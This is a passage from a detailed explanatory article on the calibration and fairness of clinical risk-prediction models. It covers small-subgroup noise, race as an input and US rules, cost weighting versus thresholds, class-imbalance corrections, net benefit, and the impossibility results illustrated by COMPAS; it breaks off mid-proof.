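The results for the smallest groups are much weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The minimum group size was 0.1% of the sample, or about 80 visits in the adult training half and 11 in the children's. For non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys, the false-negative rate fell from 0.134 with separate attributes to 0.103 with intersections (p = 0.02). But American Indian and Alaska Native children of both sexes made only 28 visits, 11 of which ended in admission. A test half would typically contain five or six of those 11, so one missed child changes the rate by nearly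 20 percentage points. Both 95% intervals ran from 0 to about 0.3. The low p-value means the improvement tended to recur when the researchers reshuffled the same visits, which is weaker evidence than if it had recurred in new patients.

Results are more reliable for larger groups. Among Asian men in the adult department, calibration error fell from 0.091 with separate attributes to 0.062 with intersections. Among Black women, it fell from 0.102 to 0.089.

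### Small groups look worse than they are

Small samples also bias measurements of miscalibration upward. Auditors usually summarize a group's miscalibration with the integrated calibration index, which is the average absolute gap between the calibration curve and the line of perfect agreement. A perfectly calibrated model should score zero, but chance pushes its estimated curve above or below that line, and taking absolute values turns every deviation into a positive error.

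Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the part of the distribution below zero folds over onto the positive side. If the true error at some point on the curve is e and its estimate has standard error σ, the average measured absolute error is

σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

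where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no true error, this comes to about 0.8σ, the noise floor. When e is large compared with σ, it is close to e and the bias disappears. In one of their illustrations, a true error of 1 percentage point measures 2.5 on average, while a true error of 4.5 points measures 4.7.

Real patients show the same effect. GUSTO-I was a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in people with heart attacks, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model to 8,830 of them and measured its calibration in random samples of the others. The average calibration error was 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients and 4.4 with 32,000. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had an average measured error of 12.0 in the smaller samples. A hospital that compared 500 patients from a minority with 32,000 from the majority could therefore find a threefold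 gap where none exists.

The Boston figures need the same caution. American Indian or Alaska Native men made about 0.1% of the adult visits, or roughly 80 in each test half. With 80 patients spread evenly over ten risk bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 11 percentage points. The measured error for these men after intersectional correction was 9.7 points, so much of it may be noise. Noise may also help explain why the average error across adult subgroups was still 6.5 points when the algorithm's target was one, although corrections that failed to carry over to the test patients would produce the same pattern. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the error levels, because all the methods were tested on the same patients.

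Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two ways to remove the bias. The plug-in method treats the measured error as the true one, calculates how much folding would inflate it, and subtracts that amount. It tends to correct too little when the true error is near zero, where folding inflates the measured error most. The inversion method finds the true error that would produce the measured one on average. Either method can correct the error curve point by point or all at once. When inversion is applied to the whole curve, it shrinks the curve by a single factor.

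Global inversion removed the most bias where the bias was largest. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, it cut the average measured error from 24.5 to 8.3 per thousand with one common way of drawing the curve. In the GUSTO samples of 500 patients, it cut the error from 13.0 to 6.7, still above the 3.9 it gave with 32,000 patients. For miscalibrated models it sometimes corrected too much, and depending on the smoothing method it could make the typical estimate up to 10% less accurate. That risk matters in an audit, because overcorrection could make a model that fails a minority look acceptable. This did not happen in the GUSTO data, where a badly calibrated model scored 14.4 after correction in samples of 500, close to the 15.8 it scored at the largest sample size.

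The correction also allows more sensible confidence intervals. Auditors usually compute these by resampling the patients, but the uncorrected index is positive in every resample, so the interval can never include zero, even for a perfect model. Global inversion can return exactly zero, so its interval can include zero. It is still unclear whether these intervals are accurate.

### Searching the data for badly served groups

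All of these methods start from a predefined list of groups, usually based on race and sex. Neher and Wolfson propose an "unfairness tree" to find groups that nobody thought to list. It sorts patients by a characteristic, such as age, and keeps running totals of the share of all actual events and the share of all predicted events. If the model is equally well calibrated at every age, the two totals rise together. The largest gap between them measures how unevenly the model is calibrated across ages.

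The algorithm then shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a real difference, at the value where the gap is largest. It then repeats the search within each part, up to five levels deep. The characteristics need not be predictors in the model, so an auditor could include income even if the model doesn't use it.

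In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree raised a false alarm 4.8% of the time and detected large miscalibration 94% of the time. When the miscalibration was small, it identified the responsible characteristics in only 6% of datasets. It also identified combinations of characteristics less reliably than single ones, so it is less useful for finding the groups that audits by one attribute miss.

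Neher and Wolfson applied it to six models of death after a heart attack in 30,510 GUSTO-I patients. All six ranked patients about equally well and were generally well calibrated overall. The tree showed that one of the more detailed models underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. The same model overestimated risk in 5,993 American patients with milder signs. Few auditors would have listed either group in advance. The patterns largely held up in separate test patients, most reliably in groups of at least 50.

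But a group of 50 in that trial would have only three or four deaths, which may justify a closer look but are far too few to fit a correction. Because the tree searches for the largest errors, the ones it reports will also tend to be exaggerated, and Neher and Wolfson describe them as exploratory. A sensible auditor would use the tree to choose groups, then estimate their corrections in new patients.

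### Race as an input

A clinic that applies a separate correction to Malay women has to know which of its patients are Malay women. Recalibration by racial group therefore uses race even when the original model does not, so the dispute over race as an input also applies to this kind of recalibration.

The case for including race is that models without it can misestimate people's risk. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this for diabetes screening, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. They fitted one model using age and body mass index (BMI) and another that added race and ethnicity. Following earlier research, they assumed that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%.

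The model without race predicts a diabetes risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 and recommends against screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that predicted risk have diabetes. It predicts a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 and recommends screening, although the true figure for such patients is 1.3%. Overall, it wrongly recommends against screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients and wrongly recommends screening for about 9% of White patients. It also underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic patients. The model with race avoids these systematic errors.

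Those percentages count mistaken decisions, and most of the mistakes are probably small. A patient whose risk is close to 1.5% has little to gain or lose from screening, because its benefits and drawbacks balance at that level. The model also used only two predictors besides race, and adding waist size or family history might make race less informative. The comparison assumes that the survey detected diabetes equally well in every group.

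Many researchers fear that including race in a model presents it as a biological cause and leads doctors to treat patients differently because of it. Coots, Linn and colleagues review this and other objections in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, though they mostly favour judging a model by its results. In most models, race is a proxy for other factors. Black men, for example, have the highest rates of lung cancer of any group of American men, and researchers attribute this to things like exposure to carcinogens and access to healthcare.

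The categories are also coarse. An American hospital would probably record the Chinese, Malay and Indian patients in the Singapore study as Asian. Even after separate corrections, the model's errors for Chinese and Malay women were in opposite directions. A single "Asian" correction would have averaged over such differences.

A second objection is that a model can turn past disadvantage into a reason for offering patients less. One calculator estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a previous caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than White women whose other characteristics were the same. Coots and colleagues think race was probably standing in for unrecorded factors such as income, education and access to care. Critics argued that doctors who relied on the calculator counselled women differently by race about whether to attempt labour. A woman steered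 towards a repeat caesarean faces a longer recovery and higher risks of infection and haemorrhage.

Supporters of including race reply that dropping it makes the estimate worse without removing the underlying disadvantage. If a woman's chance of success is low, an inflated figure could lead her into a labour with avoidable complications. The calculator's developers have since removed race and report similar overall accuracy. They did not report accuracy by racial group, so it is unclear whether the new version's estimates are misleading for some women.

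Including race in a model can direct care towards a disadvantaged group or away from it, depending on what the model predicts. In lung cancer screening, including race raises the estimated risk of many Black smokers, so they are offered more scans. This is partly why the American Thoracic Society recommended adding models that use race to the national screening criteria. But another lung cancer model predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening. Because Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, including race in that model could reduce their predicted benefit and make them less likely to be offered screening.

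Critics of using race in prediction models propose measuring the factors it stands in for, so that removing race does not leave risk misstated. The revision of UTICalc, the urinary infection calculator, took this approach and narrowed the gap in sensitivity. The approach works only if the replacement variables capture the information that race provided. Checking this requires comparing predicted and observed risk by race, so even a hospital that bans race from its models has reason to keep recording it.

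A practical objection is that those records can be incomplete or wrong. In the Boston children's data, 38.3% of visits had the race "Other", a category that included families who declined or were unable to answer and those whose race was unknown. No race-specific correction clearly applies to these patients. Supporters can reply that the clinic could use a model without race for them, which would leave them no worse off than if nobody's race were used. But that doesn't help patients whose race is recorded wrongly. If a clerk records an Asian patient as White, a diabetes model that uses race will estimate the patient's risk as even lower than a model without race would.

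The diabetes example makes a good case for using race when a high score leads to a cheap and useful test and better predictors are unavailable. The case is weaker when a low score leads doctors to withhold an option and nobody knows why the groups differ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who support including race, accept that there may be good reasons to leave it out of medical diagnosis, such as guarding against the belief that racial differences are biologically fixed. But they argue that leaving it out harms patients in every group.

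### The law in the United States

American federal rules do not ban race as an input to a clinical model, but as of late 2026 they give hospitals mixed signals about using it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The most specific rule, Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), headed *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies that prohibition to the tools clinicians use to make decisions. It covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

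Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. These duties do not cover a model that leaves out race unless it uses another protected characteristic, such as age or sex, but the general prohibition on discrimination still applies.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that contains Section 92.210. The Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which concern gender identity and do not include this section. According to the notice, the rest of the rule remains in force.

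A second change goes in the opposite direction. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) previously also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one racial group more than another without intent to discriminate. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ends this liability. HHS will still act against intentional discrimination and will consider statistical disparities as evidence of it, but the head of its civil rights office said it would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

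LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. It also notes that private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so enforcement had depended on the government. One of the deleted provisions let a funded programme give special consideration to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately.

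If a model without race misses more Black patients than White ones, that result alone no longer puts a hospital in breach of the HHS regulations under Title VI. Recalibrating the model separately for Black patients raises a different legal issue because it deliberately treats patients differently by race. The deleted provision might have helped a hospital defend that practice. Section 92.210 still requires hospitals to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race. Neither the June notice nor the July announcement addresses whether a race-specific correction would count as reducing that risk or as discrimination.

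## Should clinical costs enter through training or through the threshold?

Whom to treat depends on both a patient's risk and how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat someone needlessly, so even a perfectly recalibrated score isn't enough to decide. A developer can account for this difference in harm by weighting errors during training, or by training without weights and choosing a threshold to match. If the model fits the data well, both approaches lead to the same decisions, but only the second gives doctors and patients a probability they can use.

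### Where a 10% threshold comes from

Suppose a patient has a probability p of having the disease. Treating someone who has it brings a benefit B, compared with leaving that person untreated, so B is also the cost of a missed case. Treating someone who doesn't have it does harm H, the cost of a false alarm. On average, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)H. The gain and the loss balance when p equals

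t = H / (H + B)

and doctors should treat anyone above that level. Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021), in *Tailored Bayes*, derive this rule from the values of the four possible results (a case treated or missed, a healthy person treated or left alone). Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

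The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the costs a threshold implies. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) does this for statins. At a 10% threshold, the benefit of treating one person who would have a heart attack or stroke equals the harm of treating nine who would not. By the same arithmetic, the 2% threshold in UTICalc, the urinary infection calculator, implies that a missed infection is as bad as 49 unnecessary catheter samples.

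This assumes that p is the patient's true risk. If a model's predictions are half the true risk in one group, a 10% threshold on those predictions is a 20% threshold on true risk. Doctors would then be treating that group as though a missed case were only four times as harmful as a false alarm, although nobody chose that ratio.

### What case weights do to a probability

Models such as logistic regression learn by minimising log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from what happened. Suppose the developer multiplies the penalty by w for every patient who had the outcome. Among patients whose true risk is p, the average penalty for predicting q is then

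−wp × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The prediction that minimises it is no longer p but

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the odds by w.

| True risk | Reported risk, w = 9 | Reported risk, w = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 67% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 79% | 98% |

With w = 9, a true risk of 10% becomes a score of 50%. Treating everyone who scores above 50% on the weighted model therefore selects the same patients as treating everyone above 10% on the unweighted one. A developer who knows w can recover the true risk with the inverse formula:

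p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this on a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained versions of it on 112,120 images, with pneumonia cases weighted the same as other images, 9 times as heavily and 99 times as heavily. The scores matched the observed rate of pneumonia only with equal weights. With the two heavier weights, the scores were off by about as much as the formula predicts, and applying the inverse formula brought them close to the observed rates without further fitting.

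The practical danger is counting the cost twice. If a hospital applies a guideline's 10% threshold to a model trained with w = 9, it will treat everyone whose true risk is above 1.2%.

Case weights also don't correct a model that underestimates risk in one group. In the invented example from the first section, the model gave 300 people in group B a risk of 6% when their true risk was 12%. A weight of 9 raises their score to 36%, which is below the new cut-off of 50%, so doctors still don't treat them. The weight multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the error between the groups remains.

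### When weighting can still help

Weighting the training data by clinical costs and adjusting the threshold are equivalent only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true risk and has enough data to learn it. Suppose that risk climbs steeply until age 60 and then levels off, but the model allows only a straight line on the log-odds scale. No line will be right at every age. Ordinary fitting produces a line that suits the majority of patients, most of whom may be far below the treatment threshold. Cost weights can make the line more accurate near the threshold but less accurate elsewhere.

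Karapanagiotis and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. They first fit an ordinary model to get a rough risk p̂ for each patient, and then refit it with the weight

exp(−λ(p̂ − t)²)

A patient whose estimated risk equals the threshold t has a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the estimated risk moves away from t in either direction. Karapanagiotis and colleagues choose λ, which controls how fast the weight falls, by testing several values on held-out patients. These weights depend on a patient's estimated risk, not the outcome, so they don't inflate the odds as case weights do. They report that this method led to better treatment decisions than standard methods when predicting outcomes after heart surgery and in breast cancer.

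The drawback of weighting is that the model suits one threshold. When American cardiologists changed their statin thresholds in 2026, anyone with a model tailored to an older threshold would have had to refit it. Allowing a nonlinear effect of age might remove the need for weights, if there are enough patients to estimate the curve. Weighting seems most reasonable when the model has to be simple, perhaps because nurses add up the score by hand, and everyone will use it at the same threshold.

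### Rebalancing rare outcomes

Many developers instead weight cases because the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate, and some developers conclude that they must "correct" the imbalance before training. Three methods are common. Random undersampling discards patients without the outcome until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates patients who have it. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new cases by blending the characteristics of similar real ones.

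Balancing the classes is roughly the same as weighting each case by the number of non-cases per case. At a 1% event rate that weight is 99, so the developer in effect treats a missed case as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, only because the disease is rare.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured what this does to logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and event rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted models with and without each of the three corrections, and tested them on 100,000 new simulated patients.

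Rebalancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients. The median AUROC of the uncorrected models was never lower than that of the rebalanced ones, and undersampling often reduced AUROC. At a 1% event rate, undersampling 2,500 patients leaves only about 50 to train on, 25 with the event and 25 without.

The correction badly damaged calibration. Without it, the median calibration intercept was close to 0. With it, the median was −0.7 or lower at a 30% event rate, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The weighting formula predicts almost exactly this, because multiplying the odds by 9 at a 10% event rate adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and multiplying them by 99 at 1% adds 4.6.

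The same thing happened with real patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models to tell whether an ovarian or nearby tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. The predictors were age, tumour diameter and the number of papillary structures (small growths projecting from the tumour's wall). AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever they did to the training data. The intercept was about 0.06 without correction and between −1.3 and −1.5 with it. An error of that size gives a woman with a true risk of 10% a predicted risk of about 30%, which could send her to a specialist cancer surgeon unnecessarily.

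Rebalancing does change how many cases a model finds at a 50% cut-off. The uncorrected ovarian model found 31% of malignant tumours at that cut-off, while the rebalanced models found about 70%. But lowering the uncorrected model's cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had a similar effect without changing its predicted probabilities. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, which is hardly ever true of cancer.

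### Does the damage extend to machine learning, and can recalibration repair it?

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared six algorithms, including methods more flexible than logistic regression, such as random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. In all 18 simulated scenarios, uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as corrected ones. The effect on ranking was more mixed. When only 2% of patients had the event, rebalancing improved the AUROC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of boosted trees.

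Results from patient records mostly agree. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUROC fell by an average of 0.002 to 0.01, and calibration generally got worse. In a model of undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, undersampling left the AUROC at 0.83 and moved the intercept from −0.2 to −3.4. AUROC clearly improved only in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a larger study of 1,566 models in four health databases, in which over- and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks.

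A dissenting case study, *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, reports increases in AUROC for most algorithms, with values from 0.74 to 0.93. It argues that a badly calibrated model can still be useful if it separates low-risk from high-risk patients well. This holds when staff only need to rank patients by risk. However, the increases are inconsistent with the other studies, and similar gains can occur when copies of the same patient appear in both training and test data.

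Whether recalibration repairs the damage depends on how the developer rebalanced the data and how flexible the recalibration method is. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues shifted the intercept, which brought the median calibration intercept back to nearly 0, except when undersampling left too few patients to fit 24 predictors. This did not correct the slope, so predictions remained too extreme, particularly after SMOTE. Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration could not always undo the harm, but they adjusted only the intercept, so their result is weak evidence about methods that also adjust the slope.

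Those methods do better in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to random forests and boosted trees after SMOTE. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 6.1 percentage points to 2.1 with Platt scaling and 2.5 with isotonic regression. Models trained on the original data had a gap of 5.2 points, but Liu did not recalibrate them, which would probably have reduced their gap too. SMOTE had raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but this gain disappeared after recalibration, partly because fitting the correction used 30% of the training data. Only one of the five datasets was clinical.

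An exact formula can replace this extra fitting when the developer has used random over- or undersampling. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived one in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and found in simulations and a stroke trial that it generally gave better calibration with the same AUROC. Liu found that a similar formula fails after SMOTE, because the synthetic cases change what a typical case looks like as well as how common cases are.

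Most of this research tested resampling, not cost weights. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues left weighting for later work, and a scoping review protocol published in 2025 describes a plan to compare both approaches with no correction. Liu did test class weights, which raised the calibration gap only from 5.2 to 5.8 points, far less than the formula predicts for a model that minimises a weighted loss. One likely reason is that the random forests grew each tree until all the patients in each final branch had the same outcome. If everyone in a branch is a case, extra weight on cases can't raise its predicted risk any further. The formula is a good guide for logistic regression and for Caplin's neural network, but a developer who weights a random forest should measure the distortion instead of relying on the formula.

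Developers sometimes reject resampling and then cause the same problem with weights. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system for an event that occurs in 4.4% of time windows. Its developers avoid oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they give each event a weight of about 22. By the formula, this weight turns a 4.4% risk into a score of about 50% unless a later step corrects it.

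Few developers would notice the miscalibration that rebalancing can cause. None of the 71 empirical studies that *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined reports a measure of calibration. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study in Vietnam, found that all its models overestimated the risk of death after aggressive rebalancing, with calibration intercepts from −1.0 to −1.9. The test set included only 13 deaths, so those figures are imprecise, but they are all in the expected direction.

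### Counting benefits and harms together

If costs enter at the threshold, a developer needs a way to compare models at that threshold. AUROC ignores calibration, and accuracy counts both errors equally. Net benefit does neither. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of true positives (treated patients with the outcome) and FP the number of false positives (treated patients without it). The factor t/(1 − t) is the ratio of the two costs, H/B. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment.

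The invented group B shows how this works. Among its 1,000 patients, 120 have the event.

| Strategy at a 10% threshold | Treated with event | Treated without event | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 120 | 880 | 22.2 |
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 55.6 |
| Recalibrated model | 96 | 304 | 62.2 |

Recalibration leads doctors to treat 300 more patients, of whom 36 would have the event and 264 would not. After subtracting the harm of the 264 unnecessary treatments, the net gain is equivalent to treating 6.7 more people who would have the event. The gain is small because the newly treated patients have a risk of 12%, just above the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

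The table could also mislead someone auditing a model by subgroup. The model's predictions are correct in group A, but its net benefit there is only 22.2 per 1,000, less than half what the uncorrected model achieves in group B. Group B has twice as many events and so twice as many chances to help someone. Net benefit can show which of several strategies is best for a group, but a difference in net benefit between groups is not by itself a sign that the model serves one of them badly.

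A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. Readers who disagree about costs can each find their own threshold on the same graph. In group B, the curves for the original and recalibrated models would separate between 6% and 12% but coincide at 5% and at 15%, where the correction changes nobody's treatment. For the ovarian tumour models, rebalancing lowered the whole curve. At thresholds of 30% and above, net benefit was negative, so referring no one would have been better than following the rebalanced models.

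Decision analysts also use expected cost, which adds up the harm from both kinds of error. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that this measure uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total, rather than deriving the threshold from the costs. A miscalibrated model can therefore still score well, since raising the threshold can compensate for scores that are all too high. If doctors will apply a fixed guideline threshold, net benefit is the more realistic test.

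### When prevalence and costs are uncertain

Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is, which may differ between the hospital that tested the model and the one that uses it. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose averaging net benefit over a range of prevalences. The evaluator fixes the cost ratio and sets the range's lower and upper limits, perhaps after asking local doctors. For each prevalence in the range, the method adjusts the model's scores with Bayes' rule, reweights the test patients to match, and calculates a version of net benefit that counts avoided treatments as a benefit.

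The average weights prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on either side of 1 in 1,000, whereas an ordinary average would put most of the weight above it. Flores and colleagues show that the calculation reduces to a log loss with the scores clipped at the ends of a range. Errors outside the range don't count because they could not change a decision at any plausible prevalence.

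Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with predictions of death in American intensive care units. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for White patients. Splitting up the average accuracy showed that the predictions were better at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but were badly miscalibrated for this group. Miscalibration barely reduced accuracy for White patients. Both effects are in the same units, so an auditor can see which is larger. They caution that the sample has too few African American patients to support a general conclusion.

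The method has two limits. First, it assumes that sick patients look the same everywhere and only their number changes. That is plausible for diagnosing pneumonia, but Flores and colleagues say that predicting future events, as QRISK3 does, needs a different approach. Second, the score allows for unequal costs but requires their ratio to be known. Flores and colleagues extended it to uncertain costs, but the resulting formulas are hard to compute and interpret. A hospital unsure whether a missed case is five or nineteen times as bad as a false alarm would do better to repeat the calculation at both ratios, or read a decision curve at thresholds from 5% to 17%.

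### Weighting errors, weighting groups and varying the costs

Authors use "weighting" and "cost-sensitive" for practices whose effects on subgroups differ. The table assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true risk in every subgroup.

| Practice | Who counts for more in training | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting error types | Everyone with the outcome | Multiplies all odds by the same factor |
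| Weighting subgroups | Everyone in a chosen subgroup, with or without the outcome | None, given enough data |
| Different costs for different subgroups | People with the outcome, by an amount that depends on their subgroup | Multiplies the odds by a different factor in each subgroup |

Giving a subgroup more weight in training doesn't change the odds of the outcome within it, because the weight of its cases and non-cases rises equally. The extra weight matters only when the model can't fit every subgroup well at once, so that improving the fit for one worsens it for another. Worst-group training sets the weights automatically by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever subgroup has the poorest results. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested this for heart disease risk and found that such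 methods typically didn't increase net benefit for any group.

Setting different costs for different groups is a much stronger step, and developers can do it by accident. Suppose a developer balances cases and non-cases separately within two groups, one with a 5% event rate and one with 10%. Each case then counts as much as 19 non-cases in the first group and 9 in the second, so two patients with the same true risk of 10% score 68% and 50%. A 50% cut-off on these scores corresponds to a true risk of 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. Patients with a true risk between 5% and 10% are therefore treated only if they belong to the group with less disease.

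Pfohl and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated in every subgroup and errors cost the same in each, the same threshold is best for all of them. A lower threshold for one group may therefore compensate for scores that are too low, though recalibration is the better way to correct them. Or it may reflect a judgement, which needs its own evidence, that a missed case matters more, or a false alarm less, for people in that group.

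### Who decides what an error costs?

In principle, the people who bear the consequences should have a say. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) describes a hypothetical guideline team that consults patients and decides to treat heart attacks more aggressively when the risk of death within 30 days is above 2%. This threshold implies that the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of 49 unnecessary ones. Asking patients for a threshold is probably easier than asking for a ratio, because few can say whether a death is 30 or 60 times as bad as a week of side effects, but many could say at what risk they would accept the drug.

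The costs used in published models often have a weaker basis. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a model to detect past misuse of prescription opioids. They weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm, after including ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a search for the best model settings. They then chose one version's threshold to maximise F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are true cases and does not account for harm. A search for the best-performing settings can't determine the cost ratio, which should reflect how much each error harms patients.

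In other models, the event rate determines the cost assigned to each error. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, predicted death after heart surgery in 325 patients, 8% of whom died. They weighted deaths and survivals to count equally in total, so each death counted 11.5 times as much as a survival. If surgeons improved and only 4% died, the same rule would raise that to 24 times, although a death would be no worse than before. Clinicians agreed on how far to favour sensitivity when choosing between versions of the model, but that is not the same as weighing a missed death against what happens to a patient after a false alarm.

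Health economics offers a firmer basis for weighing benefits against harms. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) measures net benefit in years of life and accounts for when events happen, so the result can feed into a full economic evaluation. This makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to make value judgements, such as how many years of daily tablets are worth a year of life.

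The strongest reason for different thresholds is that treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose a drug prevents a fraction r of events, each event does harm D, and everyone who takes the drug bears a burden h. Treatment is worthwhile when p × r × D is greater than h, so the threshold is

t = h / (rD)

If the threshold is 10% for patients in whom the drug prevents a quarter of events, it should be 20% for patients in whom it prevents an eighth. Doubling the burden of treatment would also raise the threshold from 10% to 20%. Pfohl and colleagues note that diabetes, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis can affect the benefits and harms of statins as well as the risk of heart disease, so patients with these conditions may need a separate threshold. A separate threshold by race or sex would require evidence that the drug itself works differently or does more harm. A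 higher rate of disease is not enough, because a calibrated model already includes it in p.

Preferences are a weaker reason for giving a whole group its own threshold, because people in the same group disagree. One woman with a 7% risk may want a statin and another with a 15% risk may refuse it, and knowing the average preference of women their age would help neither of them. NICE allows for this by advising against withholding atorvastatin from people with a risk below 10% who want it. A doctor can follow that advice with a calibrated probability. A model trained at w = 9 would show the first woman a score of 40% and the second 61%, and both would be deciding from scores that already include someone else's view of the costs.

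## Why can a calibrated model not also give every group the same error rates?

When a model is calibrated in every group and doctors apply one threshold, patients with the same predicted risk get the same treatment regardless of group, but the groups' error rates can still differ widely. For example, suppose two new invented groups, again called A and B, have 1,000 patients each. Every patient has a predicted risk of either 5% or 30%, and both predictions are correct in both groups.

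| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 30% | 200, of whom 60 have the event | 600, of whom 180 have the event |
| Patients scoring 5% | 800, of whom 40 have the event | 400, of whom 20 have the event |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| False-positive rate at a 10% threshold | 140 of 900 (16%) | 420 of 800 (53%) |

At a 10% threshold, doctors treat everyone who scores 30% and nobody who scores 5%. They miss 40% of the events in group A and only 10% in group B, but they also treat more than half of the group B patients who would have stayed well. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the error rates differ because group A has far more low-risk patients. Its 800 patients who score 5% have 40 events, which doctors miss because each patient's risk was too low to justify treatment.

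### Three proofs

The problem became well known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. Three papers then explained how both findings could be true.

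Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have it should also get the same average score in both groups. They proved that no method can meet all three unless the groups have the same prevalence (the share of people with the outcome) or the model predicts every outcome with certainty.

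The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of events. If the prevalence is p, and the average score is y among patients with the event and x among those without, then

(1 − p)x + py = p

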